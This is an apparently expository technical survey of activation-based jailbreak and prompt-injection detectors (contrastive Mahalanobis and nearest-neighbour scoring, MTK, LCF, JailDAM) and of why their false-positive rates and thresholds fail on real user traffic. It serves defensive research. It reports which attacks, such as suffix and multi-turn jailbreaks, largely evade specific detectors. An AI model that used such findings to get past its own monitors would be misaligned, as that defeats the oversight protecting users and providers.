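A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. A model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has about 32 layers, and each list contains about 4,000 numbers. A detector can treat one of these lists as the coordinates of a point, so that prompts that the model processes similarly lie close together.

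Most detectors use only the activations at the last token of the prompt. These can carry information from every earlier token, and the model uses them to predict the first token of its reply. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* compares this choice with averaging over several tokens on LLaVA, a model that takes images and text. At one layer, a detector had an AUROC of 0.977 with the last token, 0.908 with the average of the last five tokens and 0.727 with the average of all of them. Averaging seems to dilute the signal, just as averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short adversarial suffix.

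### The Mahalanobis distance

Suppose benign activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The Mahalanobis distance of a new point z is

D(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ).

In one dimension this is the number of standard deviations between z and the mean. With more dimensions, it also takes account of correlations.

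Take an invented case with two dimensions. Among benign prompts, each dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The benign points therefore form a narrow ellipse running from lower left to upper right. The squared distance of a point (a, b) is

(a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36.

The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the centre. The first lies along the ellipse's long axis and has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1, while the second lies along the short axis and has a distance of 6.3. The second distance is larger because that point's coordinates rarely occur together, although each is unremarkable by itself.

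With 4,096 dimensions, Σ has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimated matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. Shrinkage, the usual remedy, blends the estimate with the covariance of data that varies equally in every direction. In the two-dimensional case, an equal blend halves the correlation to 0.4, and the two distances become 2.4 and 3.7. Shrinkage makes the calculation possible but reduces the contrast between the points.

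### Why unfamiliar prompts look harmful

Suppose the point (2, −2) is a harmful prompt and (−2, 2) is a harmless question on a subject missing from the benign data. Both are 6.3 from the benign centre. A detector that uses only the benign distribution gives them the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

In 2025, Nian and colleagues proposed JailDAM, a one-class detector for models that accept images and text. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder is trained only on benign inputs, so it should rebuild similar inputs well and others badly, and the rebuilding error serves as the detector score. Its inputs are embeddings from a separate model, CLIP, rather than activations from the protected model, but the logic is the same.

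*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of MM-Vet, a collection of harmless questions about images. The paper first tested it on the rest of MM-Vet and a set of attacks, then added two kinds of harmless input absent from its training data: medical images with questions, and plain text instructions.

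| Benign inputs in the test | AUROC | Precision | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training data | 0.913 | 0.949 | 97.6% |
| Same collection plus two unfamiliar ones | 0.706 | 0.569 | 94.5% |

At a precision of 0.949 there is one false alarm for every 19 correct flags, and at 0.569 there are about three for every four. Part of this fall in precision comes from the larger number of harmless inputs in the test, which produce more false alarms even if the FPR stays the same. The TPR also changed although the autoencoder and the attacks did not, which suggests the researchers chose a new threshold. AUROC depends on neither the threshold nor the number of harmless inputs, so its fall is better evidence that the ranking got worse.

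The average reconstruction errors explain why. They were 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so harmless questions about medical images looked slightly more suspicious on average than jailbreaks.

### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Representational Contrastive Scoring also measures the distance to harmful examples. In the two-dimensional case, suppose that known harmful prompts form a cloud of the same shape centred at (3, −3).

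| Prompt | Point | Distance to benign | Distance to harmful | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and harmless | (2, 2) | 2.1 | 9.7 | −7.6 |
| Unfamiliar and harmless | (−2, 2) | 6.3 | 15.8 | −9.5 |
| Harmful | (2, −2) | 6.3 | 3.2 | +3.2 |

The subtraction breaks the tie between the last two prompts only because the unfamiliar harmless prompt and the harmful one lie on opposite sides of the benign cloud. A harmless prompt at (4, −4) would score +9.5, higher than the harmful prompt in the table, and a new kind of attack at (−2, 2) would score −9.5 and go undetected.

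#### Choosing a layer

The method first searches for a layer where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts are far apart, using SGXSTest, a set of 100 prompt pairs. The prompts in each pair have almost the same wording and topic, but only one is harmful, so a difference in topic can't explain the separation.

The method scores each layer on three measures. The first is the width of the gap around the best flat boundary between the two groups. The second, the silhouette score, is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is an example's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other. The third is the distance between the two group averages, divided by the typical spread within a group. The method then puts the three on a common scale and averages them.

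Of LLaVA's 32 layers, layers 14 to 16 scored highest, and the combined measure had a correlation of more than 0.8 across layers with how well the detectors worked. Ordinary unpaired prompts gave a similar result, with layers 17, 19 and 20 scoring highest. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* attributes this to early layers capturing low-level features and late layers specialising in predicting the next token, which leaves the middle layers with the most information about meaning.

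#### Learning a projection

Next, a small neural network reduces the 4,096 activations to 256 numbers. It is trained on 1,000 benign and 1,000 harmful inputs from six datasets. Training aims to group inputs from the same dataset and separate those from different datasets, so that different kinds of harmless prompt stay distinct. It also aims to push the average benign input away from the average harmful one.

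The projection improves the results, but the method already ranks inputs well without it. On layer 16 of LLaVA, the projection raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis version from 0.950 to 0.986 and the accuracy from 79.1% to 91.0%.

#### Computing the score

The two detectors differ only in the final step. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a separate bell curve to each dataset and computes

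MCD(z) = (distance to the nearest benign dataset) − (distance to the nearest harmful dataset),

with both distances being Mahalanobis distances. K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD), the 50th-neighbour score introduced earlier, fits no curves. It scales every vector to length 1 and computes

KCD(z) = r_b − r_m,

where r_b and r_m are the distances to the 50th-nearest benign and harmful examples. Using the 50th neighbour instead of the first keeps a few odd or mislabelled examples from deciding the score.

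Both formulas only roughly approximate the likelihood ratio. For KCD, the usual density estimate makes the log-ratio proportional to log r_b − log r_m, apart from a constant. KCD omits the logarithms, which can change how inputs are ranked. Distances of 0.2 and 0.1 give a KCD score of 0.1 and a log difference of 0.69, while distances of 1.0 and 0.8 give a KCD score of 0.2 and a log difference of 0.22. MCD has a similar problem because a bell curve's log-likelihood depends on the squared distance and on the curve's spread. With equal numbers of benign and harmful examples, KCD and the log-ratio agree on which inputs score above zero. But a provider that wants a very low FPR needs a threshold well above zero, where the two can disagree.

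### What the harmful examples add

JailDAM-RCS is the cleanest test of the contrast because it keeps JailDAM's embeddings and type of network. It trains a second autoencoder on harmful inputs and subtracts that autoencoder's error from the benign autoencoder's error. An input scores high if the benign autoencoder reconstructs it badly and the harmful one reconstructs it well.

The test used 1,000 benign and 900 harmful inputs from collections or attack types that were not in the training data. Some benign inputs were questions that look harmful. For MCD and KCD, the table gives averages over 20 runs.

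| Detector | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM (benign autoencoder) | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM-RCS (benign and harmful autoencoders) | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD on LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD on LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD on Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| MCD on Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |

Adding the harmful autoencoder raised JailDAM's AUROC by 0.126. At the chosen thresholds, nearly all of the improvement came from catching more attacks, and the FPR fell by less than three percentage points. In the invented service, JailDAM-RCS would catch 93 misuse prompts and flag about 244,000 harmless ones.

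This result is weaker evidence for normalisation than it first appears, because the comparison didn't correct a finished misuse detector's score with a benign background model. It started from a benign model and added a model of harm, along with 1,000 harmful examples that the original JailDAM never had. Some of the improvement may come from that extra information. Isolating the effect of the benign model would also require the results of the harmful autoencoder alone. Labels alone don't guarantee success, though. A logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, had an AUROC of only 0.617 on embeddings from FLAVA, another general-purpose model.

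MCD and KCD rank inputs better than JailDAM-RCS, but their FPRs of roughly 10% to 25% are still far above what a large service could accept. The researchers chose thresholds to balance false positives and false negatives, so a provider could pick stricter ones. However, AUROC depends very little on performance below 1% FPR, so a value approaching 0.99 doesn't support the researchers' claim that the TPR would stay high there. The FPR was also unstable. For KCD on LLaVA, its standard deviation was 6.1 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random seed, perhaps because the projection has about a million parameters and only 2,000 training examples.

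The harmful examples also limit which attacks the method can find. Its accuracy on multi-turn jailbreaks, which approach a harmful request gradually over several messages, was 11.2% when it had no examples of them. Five to ten examples improved this greatly. A provider that keeps collecting new attacks could therefore adapt the method quickly, but would still miss the first attacks of each new kind.

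### Ranks instead of distances

The same distance between activations can be large at one layer and ordinary at another, so *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses ranks instead of raw distances. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who tested spam detection.) Its detector, MTK, stores 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful requests without jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK sorts all 1,600 by distance from the new prompt, finds the ten nearest benign examples and averages their ranks.

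The table gives a worked example for an invented prompt at three layers, using the three nearest benign examples instead of ten. B stands for a benign example and H for a harmful one.

| Layer | Nearest reference examples, in order | Positions of the first three B | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | B B H B | 1, 2, 4 | 2.3 |
| Middle | H H H B H B H B | 4, 6, 8 | 6.0 |
| Late | B H B B | 1, 3, 4 | 2.7 |

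The lowest possible mean rank here is 2, when the three nearest examples are all benign. Anything above 2 comes from harmful examples that are nearer. In the middle layer, three harmful examples are nearer than the first B, four are nearer than the second and five are nearer than the third. Their average is 4, and 2 + 4 gives the mean rank of 6. With ten benign neighbours, the minimum is 5.5 and the same rule applies:

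mean rank = 5.5 + average number of harmful examples nearer than each benign neighbour.

The rank therefore compares benign and harmful examples, and it corrects for unfamiliarity. If a new subject doubles a prompt's distance from every reference example, the order stays the same and so does the rank. But if nearly all the chemistry in the reference set is harmful, a harmless chemistry question will still have a high rank.

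Repeating the calculation at every layer gives a list of ranks, called a trajectory in MTK. Zhang and colleagues found that jailbreaks from one attack, AutoDAN, most resembled harmful requests in the middle layers and became more like benign prompts in the later ones. To find such patterns, MTK uses an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that split the data at random, so that unusual points tend to end up alone after few splits. The forest is trained only on benign trajectories, and the provider sets the threshold at a quantile of their scores. MTK is thus a one-class detector, although its inputs already include a comparison with harmful requests.

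#### Harmless prompts that look malicious

Zhang and colleagues set each detector's threshold to give a false positive rate (FPR) of about 5% on ordinary instructions, then measured the FPR on OR-Bench. The attacks were GCG suffixes. They also retrained the rival detectors with OR-Bench prompts labelled as benign. The rival detectors in the table use hidden activations (HSF and SaP), a second language model (SelfDefend) or small random changes to the prompt (SmoothLLM).

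| Detector | OR-Bench FPR | TPR | OR-Bench FPR after retraining | TPR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 32% | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| SaP | 3% | 73% | 1% | 41% |
| SelfDefend | 55% | 99% | 26% | 99% |
| SmoothLLM | 4% | 95% | 2% | 81% |
| MTK | 2% | 95% | – | – |

MTK had the best combination of the two rates, but its 2% does not show how it would treat an unfamiliar kind of alarming prompt. Of its 800 benign reference prompts, 200 came from OR-Bench, so a test prompt from OR-Bench was likely to have close benign neighbours. This would also explain why MTK flagged fewer of the alarming prompts than of the ordinary ones. Retraining helped the other detectors in a similar way, which makes the comparison fairer, but there is no figure for MTK without those 200 prompts.

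A version for images and text wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless inputs that look malicious on LLaVA and 7.3% on Qwen-VL. In the same test, JailDAM wrongly flagged 27.1% and 21.4%. Here too, 50 of MTK's 300 benign reference examples came from the benchmark used in the test.

#### Low false-positive rates and the choice of reference set

Zhang and colleagues report results at several low false positive rates (FPRs), which is unusual in this literature. The table shows the share of GCG attacks that each detector caught. HiddenDetect compares activations with a direction associated with refusal.

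| Detector | 0.1% FPR | 1% FPR | 2.5% FPR | 5% FPR | 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSF | 12% | 19% | 30% | 31% | 43% |
| HiddenDetect | 3% | 52% | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| MTK | 19% | 74% | 90% | 93% | 95% |

MTK performs best throughout, but its TPR drops from 74% at 1% FPR to 19% at 0.1% FPR. At 0.1%, it would catch 19 misuse prompts in the invented service and raise about 1,000 false alarms. The figures at 0.1% are also uncertain. Two of the paper's other tests had only 500 benign prompts each, so a single false alarm gives an FPR of 0.2%. Performance at 5% FPR may not carry over to other data. In an independent audit by Tehabsim and colleagues, MTK missed most of one suffix attack at about that rate. Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about MTK and found MTK harder to evade than competing methods.

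The choice of reference set makes a large difference, as it did in speaker verification. With harmful requests from SafeRLHF, the AUROC on Llama 2 was 0.929 when the benign examples came from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and 0.818 when they came from UltraChat conversations. Averaged over three attacks, AUROC rose from 0.838 with 200 examples of each kind to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600. The default of 800 was the best of the sizes tried on those attacks, so the headline results may slightly overstate performance.

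### Calibrating on benign prompts alone

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) describes a detector, LCF, that needs only 200 benign examples, so a provider can use it without suitable harmful examples. LCF is designed to detect jailbreaks, backdoors and instructions hidden in documents.

LCF looks at how activations change from one layer to the next. If h_ℓ is the last token's activation vector at layer ℓ, the change is

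δ_ℓ = h_{ℓ+1} − h_ℓ.

From the benign examples, LCF estimates the mean and standard deviation of every dimension of δ_ℓ. For a new prompt, it expresses each dimension as a number of standard deviations from the mean, then takes the square root of the sum of squares:

s_ℓ = ‖ (δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ) / σ_ℓ ‖.

This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between dimensions. In the two-dimensional case above, it would give both (2, 2) and (2, −2) a distance of 2.8. The simplification is hard to avoid because 200 examples are too few to estimate millions of correlations.

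With 4,096 dimensions, a typical benign prompt has an s_ℓ of about 64, since each dimension adds about 1 to the sum of squares. If 40 dimensions each lie five standard deviations from their means, s_ℓ rises to about 71. Whether 71 is unusual depends on how much s_ℓ varies across benign prompts at that layer. LCF therefore converts each layer's score to a z-score, again using the benign examples. It then computes a full Mahalanobis distance over all the layers' z-scores. The models tested have only 28 to 48 layers, so LCF can estimate the correlations between the layers' z-scores with shrinkage.

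LCF uses the same means and standard deviations for every input and has no second model, so it doesn't estimate what score a particular prompt should have if it were harmless. Standardising the layers affects the ranking by changing how much each layer counts, but LCF remains a one-class detector. The final distance ignores direction, so a harmless prompt whose activations change unusually little between layers can score as high as one whose activations change a lot.

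#### Detection and false alarms

Min and colleagues tested LCF on four language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It flagged 92% to 100% of prompts based on DAN (a well-known role-play template), 62% to 100% of softer role-play prompts and about 65% to 99% of GCG attacks. Harmful requests without a jailbreak were harder to detect on some models. LCF flagged 92% of them on Qwen2.5 14B but only 27% on Llama 3 8B. The Llama figure is not far above LCF's FPR in the jailbreak tests, where it flagged 13% to 22% of harmless prompts.

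The largest deviations for jailbreaks came in layers 0 to 5, and Min and colleagues attribute them to unusual patterns of tokens. This is more consistent with detecting unusual wording than with detecting harm. Representational Contrastive Scoring, which uses pairs of similarly worded prompts to select layers, found the best separation much later in the network.

Comparing LCF with LLMScan, a supervised detector, gives some idea of how much performance LCF loses by using no harmful examples. LLMScan trains a classifier on labelled examples for each model and type of attack. Its average AUROC was 0.16 higher than LCF's on Llama 3 and 0.03 higher on Qwen2.5 14B, though it was trained on the same attacks it had to detect.

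LCF's intended FPR was 10%, and Min and colleagues attribute the overshoot to the small calibration set. If chance in drawing the 200 examples were the only cause, the true rate would usually lie between about 6% and 14%, and would fall below 10% about as often as above. The way LCF sets its threshold plausibly also raises the rate. It scores each benign example with a final covariance matrix estimated from the others, but as the paper describes the procedure, the means and standard deviations of the individual dimensions still include the example being scored. This would make calibration examples look slightly more typical than new prompts and set the threshold too low.

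The 200 examples must also resemble the traffic of the service being monitored. Min and colleagues report that calibration on general instructions did not transfer to an email assistant or to questions about code. As with JailDAM and the medical images, the detector had learned what was normal in one setting and was then used in another where normal inputs were different.

### What each method treats as background

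The methods use benign data in different ways, and most of them need harmful data too.

| Method | Role of the benign data | Harmful data needed | Reported FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | The only model; no correction | None | 27% |
| JailDAM-RCS | Background for a model of harm | 1,000 harmful inputs, including jailbreaks | 24% |
| MCD and KCD | Background for a model of harm | The same 1,000 inputs | About 10–25% |
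| MTK | Neighbours to rank against harmful ones, and training data for the isolation forest | 800 harmful requests, no jailbreaks | About 5% on ordinary prompts, 2% on OR-Bench |
| LCF | The only model; no correction | None | 13–22% on jailbreak tests |

The rates come from different tests and thresholds, so they can't be used to rank the methods. MTK's 5%, for example, results from the threshold Zhang and colleagues chose.

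A provider without harmful examples could instead try subtracting the distance to a background model of general text, as *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* does with a model fitted to all the training data. None of the results above comes from this method. It would not have helped in the two-dimensional case if general text formed a round cloud centred at (0, 0). The harmful prompt at (2, −2) and the harmless one at (−2, 2) would be equally far from that centre, so subtracting this distance from both scores would leave them tied.

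## Does the false-positive rate hold on real user traffic?

The false-positive rate usually rises on real user traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated research collection, and in 15 of 20 cases the same thresholds flagged between 11% and 30% of prompts from real users. Comparing prompts with stored examples did not prevent this. MTK, which ranks a prompt's benign neighbours against harmful ones, exceeded the 5% target by more on average than an ordinary linear classifier did. Setting the threshold on real prompts roughly restores the intended rate, but the detectors then miss far more attacks.

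### What a quantile threshold guarantees

Suppose a provider scores n benign prompts and sets the threshold at the k-th highest score. The usual assumption is that a new benign prompt is exchangeable with those n, which means that all orderings of the n + 1 scores are equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking each of the n + 1 ranks, and it exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top k. Ignoring ties,

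P(false positive) = k / (n + 1).

With 200 prompts and k = 10, the probability is just under 5%. The result doesn't depend on how the detector works or on the shape of its score distribution, so it applies to normalised scores as well as raw ones.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets that the provider might have drawn. With sets of 200 prompts, the true rate varies around 5% from set to set, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so 3% or 7% would not be surprising.

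Exchangeability fails if the new prompts come from a different source than the calibration prompts. It also fails if the calibration prompts were used to build the background model, as may have happened with LCF. In a misuse-against-benign ratio, those prompts get scores that are too low, which makes the threshold too low.

### From curated prompts to real ones

Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internals, along with windowed perplexity, on four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They set each threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, then measured the FPR on 500 prompts each from ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real chatbot use. One of the detectors, GradSafe, compares a prompt's gradients (the changes to a model's weights that training on the prompt would cause) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. The linear probe is a logistic regression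 trained on the same 1,600 reference examples that MTK uses.

The table gives the FPR on ToxicChat at thresholds meant to flag 5%.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

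On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and model had false-positive rates above 9%. If Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, a measured rate would exceed about 9% by chance only one time in twenty. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of real prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

MTK and the linear probe make a useful comparison because they use the same reference examples. MTK's average FPR was 22% and the probe's was 16%, so ranking benign neighbours against harmful ones did not make the threshold carry over better. The two detectors also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation.

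Part of the problem for both was that 300 of their 800 benign reference examples came from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues removed exact overlaps from the calibration set, but other Dolly prompts still resembled the references and got low scores, which lowered the threshold. This can't be the whole explanation, since perplexity uses no reference examples and its FPR rose too. The small size of the calibration set wasn't the cause, because when they set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with Dolly.

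Some of the flagged WildChat prompts may have been misuse, because an automatic process labelled them benign. But removing the prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak had little effect on the false-positive rate.

A provider can remove most of the excess false positives by setting the threshold on real prompts. On Llama 2, setting it on ToxicChat reduced MTK's FPR to 5.4%, but its average TPR over the twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Llama 3, the TPR fell from 93.3% to 74.2%. The higher detection rates had depended on flagging between a tenth and a quarter of ordinary users' prompts.

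Among detectors that used model internals, the linear probe on Llama 3 had the highest average TPR at a 1% target FPR, at 41.6%. MTK's averages ranged from 12.5% to 36.9%, well below the 74% its developers reported for GCG attacks at 1% FPR on different data. The attackers submitted published jailbreaks without knowing about the detector or trying to evade it, so an adaptive attacker could presumably do better.

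### Changing the reference set

A threshold is easy to reset, but MTK's scores also depend on which examples it stores. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this with SAA, the suffix attack that MTK mostly missed on Llama 2. On Llama 3, they put 850 different harmful requests in the attack's template. MTK could detect the underlying requests, catching 96.9% without the suffix, but it caught only 0.7% when the suffix was included.

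Of MTK's harmful reference requests, 600 come from PKU-SafeRLHF. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of these with prompts built like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with other ordinary requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. After each change, they retrained the isolation forest and reset the threshold for 5% FPR. Each cell gives the TPR on SAA, followed by the average TPR on the other eleven attack families.

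| Replacement | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.2%, 78.5% | 43.8%, 47.2% | 1.1%, 56.3% |
| Ordinary harmful requests | 0.0%, 55.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 0.9%, 55.9% |
| Prompts built like SAA | 70.6%, 56.4% | 100%, 72.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like examples raised detection of SAA from almost zero to 100%, but lowered detection of the other attacks by six or seven percentage points. The control had no such effect, so the increase came from the content of the new examples. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA and cut detection of the other attacks from 47.2% to 9.5%.

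Adding similar harmful examples may have succeeded where it did because it gave SAA prompts more harmful neighbours. On every model except Mistral, SAA prompts originally had fewer harmful examples among their nearest neighbours than ordinary benign prompts did, so MTK rated them as less harmful. On Mistral, they already had more harmful neighbours than benign prompts did, so there was less to correct, but this doesn't explain why the other attacks became so hard to detect.

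Detection also depends on which reference examples happen to be drawn. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew only these examples on Mistral, keeping the test prompts and the forest's random settings fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. The draws used in MTK's public release were unusually favourable. Of 50 draws tried for each model, the released one had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Even three badly formatted entries in the harmful examples affected how well MTK ranked SAA prompts on Llama 2. A provider that adds each newly discovered attack to its reference set would therefore have to retest the detector on all the earlier attacks.

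### How many benign prompts a low rate requires

Moving from a 1% target to 0.1% requires much more data, both to set the threshold and to check it.

If the threshold is the k-th highest of n calibration scores, the expected FPR is k / (n + 1), so a target of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration prompts. With 999, the threshold is the highest score, and the true FPR has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. This uncertainty shrinks only as more calibration prompts score above the threshold. With 100,000 prompts, about 100 do, and the standard deviation of the true FPR falls to roughly a tenth of the target.

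To check the threshold, the provider needs separate benign prompts. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at

n = log(0.05) / log(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

A provider that sees no false alarms in about 3,000 prompts can claim, with 95% confidence, that the FPR is below 0.1%. With one false alarm, it needs about 4,700 prompts to make the same claim, and with five it needs about 10,500. Even a detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half that limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a false alarm. By the same calculation, a clean result on the 500 prompts that Tehabsim and colleagues used for each FPR would show only that the rate was below 0.6%.

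These figures also assume that the prompts are independent. Real prompts come in clusters: one toxicologist, for example, may send dozens that all score high. If each user contributes ten prompts and the correlation between false alarms from the same user is 0.2, the variance of the measured rate is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times what it would be with independent prompts. The 3,000 prompts then carry about as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

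Mislabelled prompts are another obstacle at this level. *JailbreaksOverTime* found 54 hidden jailbreaks among about 19,700 WildChat prompts while preparing its benign data. If those 54 prompts had stayed labelled "benign", a perfect detector would have appeared to have an FPR of 0.27%.

### Jailbreaks that change over time

A detector's error rates may change from month to month. *JailbreaksOverTime* follows a detector from February to December 2023, using the cleaned WildChat prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks. The detector is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on labelled prompts from the first month. Without further training, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months.

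The researchers compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week, one on human labels and the other on labels that the previous week's detector had assigned.

| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

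Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for it to recognise most new versions before learning from them. But it needed enough human labels to start with. With only one week of them, the self-trained detector could not reach 0.1% FPR, and at 1% FPR it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than a detector with no retraining.

The table compares detectors at equal false-positive rates, so it shows how well each one ranked prompts, but not whether a threshold chosen in February would still have flagged 0.1% of benign prompts in December.

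The changes in the data may also be milder than those a provider would face. The researchers built 3,000 of the jailbreaks by sampling from 76 published templates according to their popularity on a website, and they assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. When they tried kinds of attack missing from the training data, the self-trained detector caught only 12% of GCG prompts and 9% of AutoDAN prompts.

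If the provider regularly updates the background model, attacks that the detector misses could also contaminate it, and each update would then make those attacks harder to detect.

### Benign prompts from an unfamiliar source

Ordinary users also send kinds of text that the detector has never seen. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect on 105,000 inputs from 18 datasets by repeatedly training a linear probe on all but one dataset and testing it on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.996 when the training and test data came from the same datasets and 0.912 when they did not. On three other models, AUROC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

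Five of the datasets contain only benign text, so the share flagged in each is its false-positive rate. These rates differed greatly even though the cut-off on the probe's output was the same.

| Benign dataset left out of training | FPR |
|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% |
| SoftAge (prompts written by people) | 4.9% |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% |
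| Enron (company emails) | 17.4% |

When the training data did include other Enron emails, the false-positive rate on Enron was only 0.8%. Dolly has the lowest rate here, as one might expect of clean, simple instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues also got their misleading thresholds from Dolly.

One remedy is to remove whatever distinguishes one dataset from another, and Fomin tried a version of it. A classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using only the prompt's activations. Fomin deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset and retrained the probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points on average, whereas deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. But the changes on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21 points on one attack dataset and falling by 34 on another.

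This differs from subtracting a background score, but it has the problem described earlier with topics. Features that identify the source of a text also carry some evidence about harm, so removing them removes that evidence too. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried came close to closing the gap. A detector that compared Mahalanobis distances to the average benign and average malicious activations also did worse than the ordinary probe (76.0% accuracy against 81.8%). Contrasting with benign data therefore gave no protection against unfamiliar sources in this test.

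A threshold carried over to new conditions also affects which attacks get through. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied three public detectors of prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in a document or web page to take control of a model. Each threshold was set to flag 1% of 399 harmless prompts, so only about four prompts scored above it. Biswas then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the kind of attack.

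The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the missed attacks had an average score of 0.01 or less in every case. Lowering the threshold slightly or sending borderline cases to a reviewer would not catch such attacks. A background model could help only if the attacks still scored a little higher than similar harmless documents.

Biswas also shows how a common summary statistic hides these misses. Calibration error measures the average gap between a detector's stated probabilities and the actual frequency of attacks. In a test with 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, one detector had a low calibration error of 0.062 overall, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. Even missing every attack with complete confidence could add no more than 60/838, or 0.072, to the overall figure. This limit would be lower if attacks were rarer.

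### Separate backgrounds for languages, domains and customers

If benign scores shift with the source of a prompt, a provider could estimate a separate background for each language, subject or customer, much as the speaker verification systems did for each type of telephone. The main obstacle is collecting enough data for each background.

A service with 20 languages and 10 subjects would have 200 groups, one for each language-subject pair. Giving each group its own threshold and showing that its FPR is below 0.1% would require at least 3,000 checked benign prompts per group, or 600,000 in total, even if none caused a false alarm.

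It takes much less data to estimate only the average and spread of benign scores in each group, z-score each prompt against its own group and set one threshold for all groups. With 100 prompts per group, this takes 20,000 prompts, and about 20 of them would score above a threshold set for a 0.1% FPR.

The saving makes each group's FPR less certain. With 100 prompts, the estimate of a group's average is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, an error of that size moves the group's FPR from 0.1% to about 0.14% or 0.07%, depending on its direction. Underestimating the spread by 7%, also a typical error, doubles the FPR to 0.2%. A single threshold also gives every group the same FPR only if the highest scores are equally extreme in each group after standardising. If benign code produces more extreme scores than benign chat, programmers will get most of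 the false alarms even if the estimated averages and spreads are exactly right.

A chatbot provider could blend each group's average score with the overall average, so that smaller groups rely more on the overall one. Under the speaker systems' weight of n/(n + 16), where n is the number of prompts in the group, a group's own average would count for 20% with 4 prompts and 91% with 160. The constant 16 suited telephone speech, and the provider would have to choose its own based on how much its groups really differ.

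Background models for individual customers are harder to justify. A new customer has no history, and if someone uses an account only for misuse, a background model fitted to that account will treat misuse as normal. Fitting it to other customers in the same line of work would avoid this, if the provider knows what that work is.

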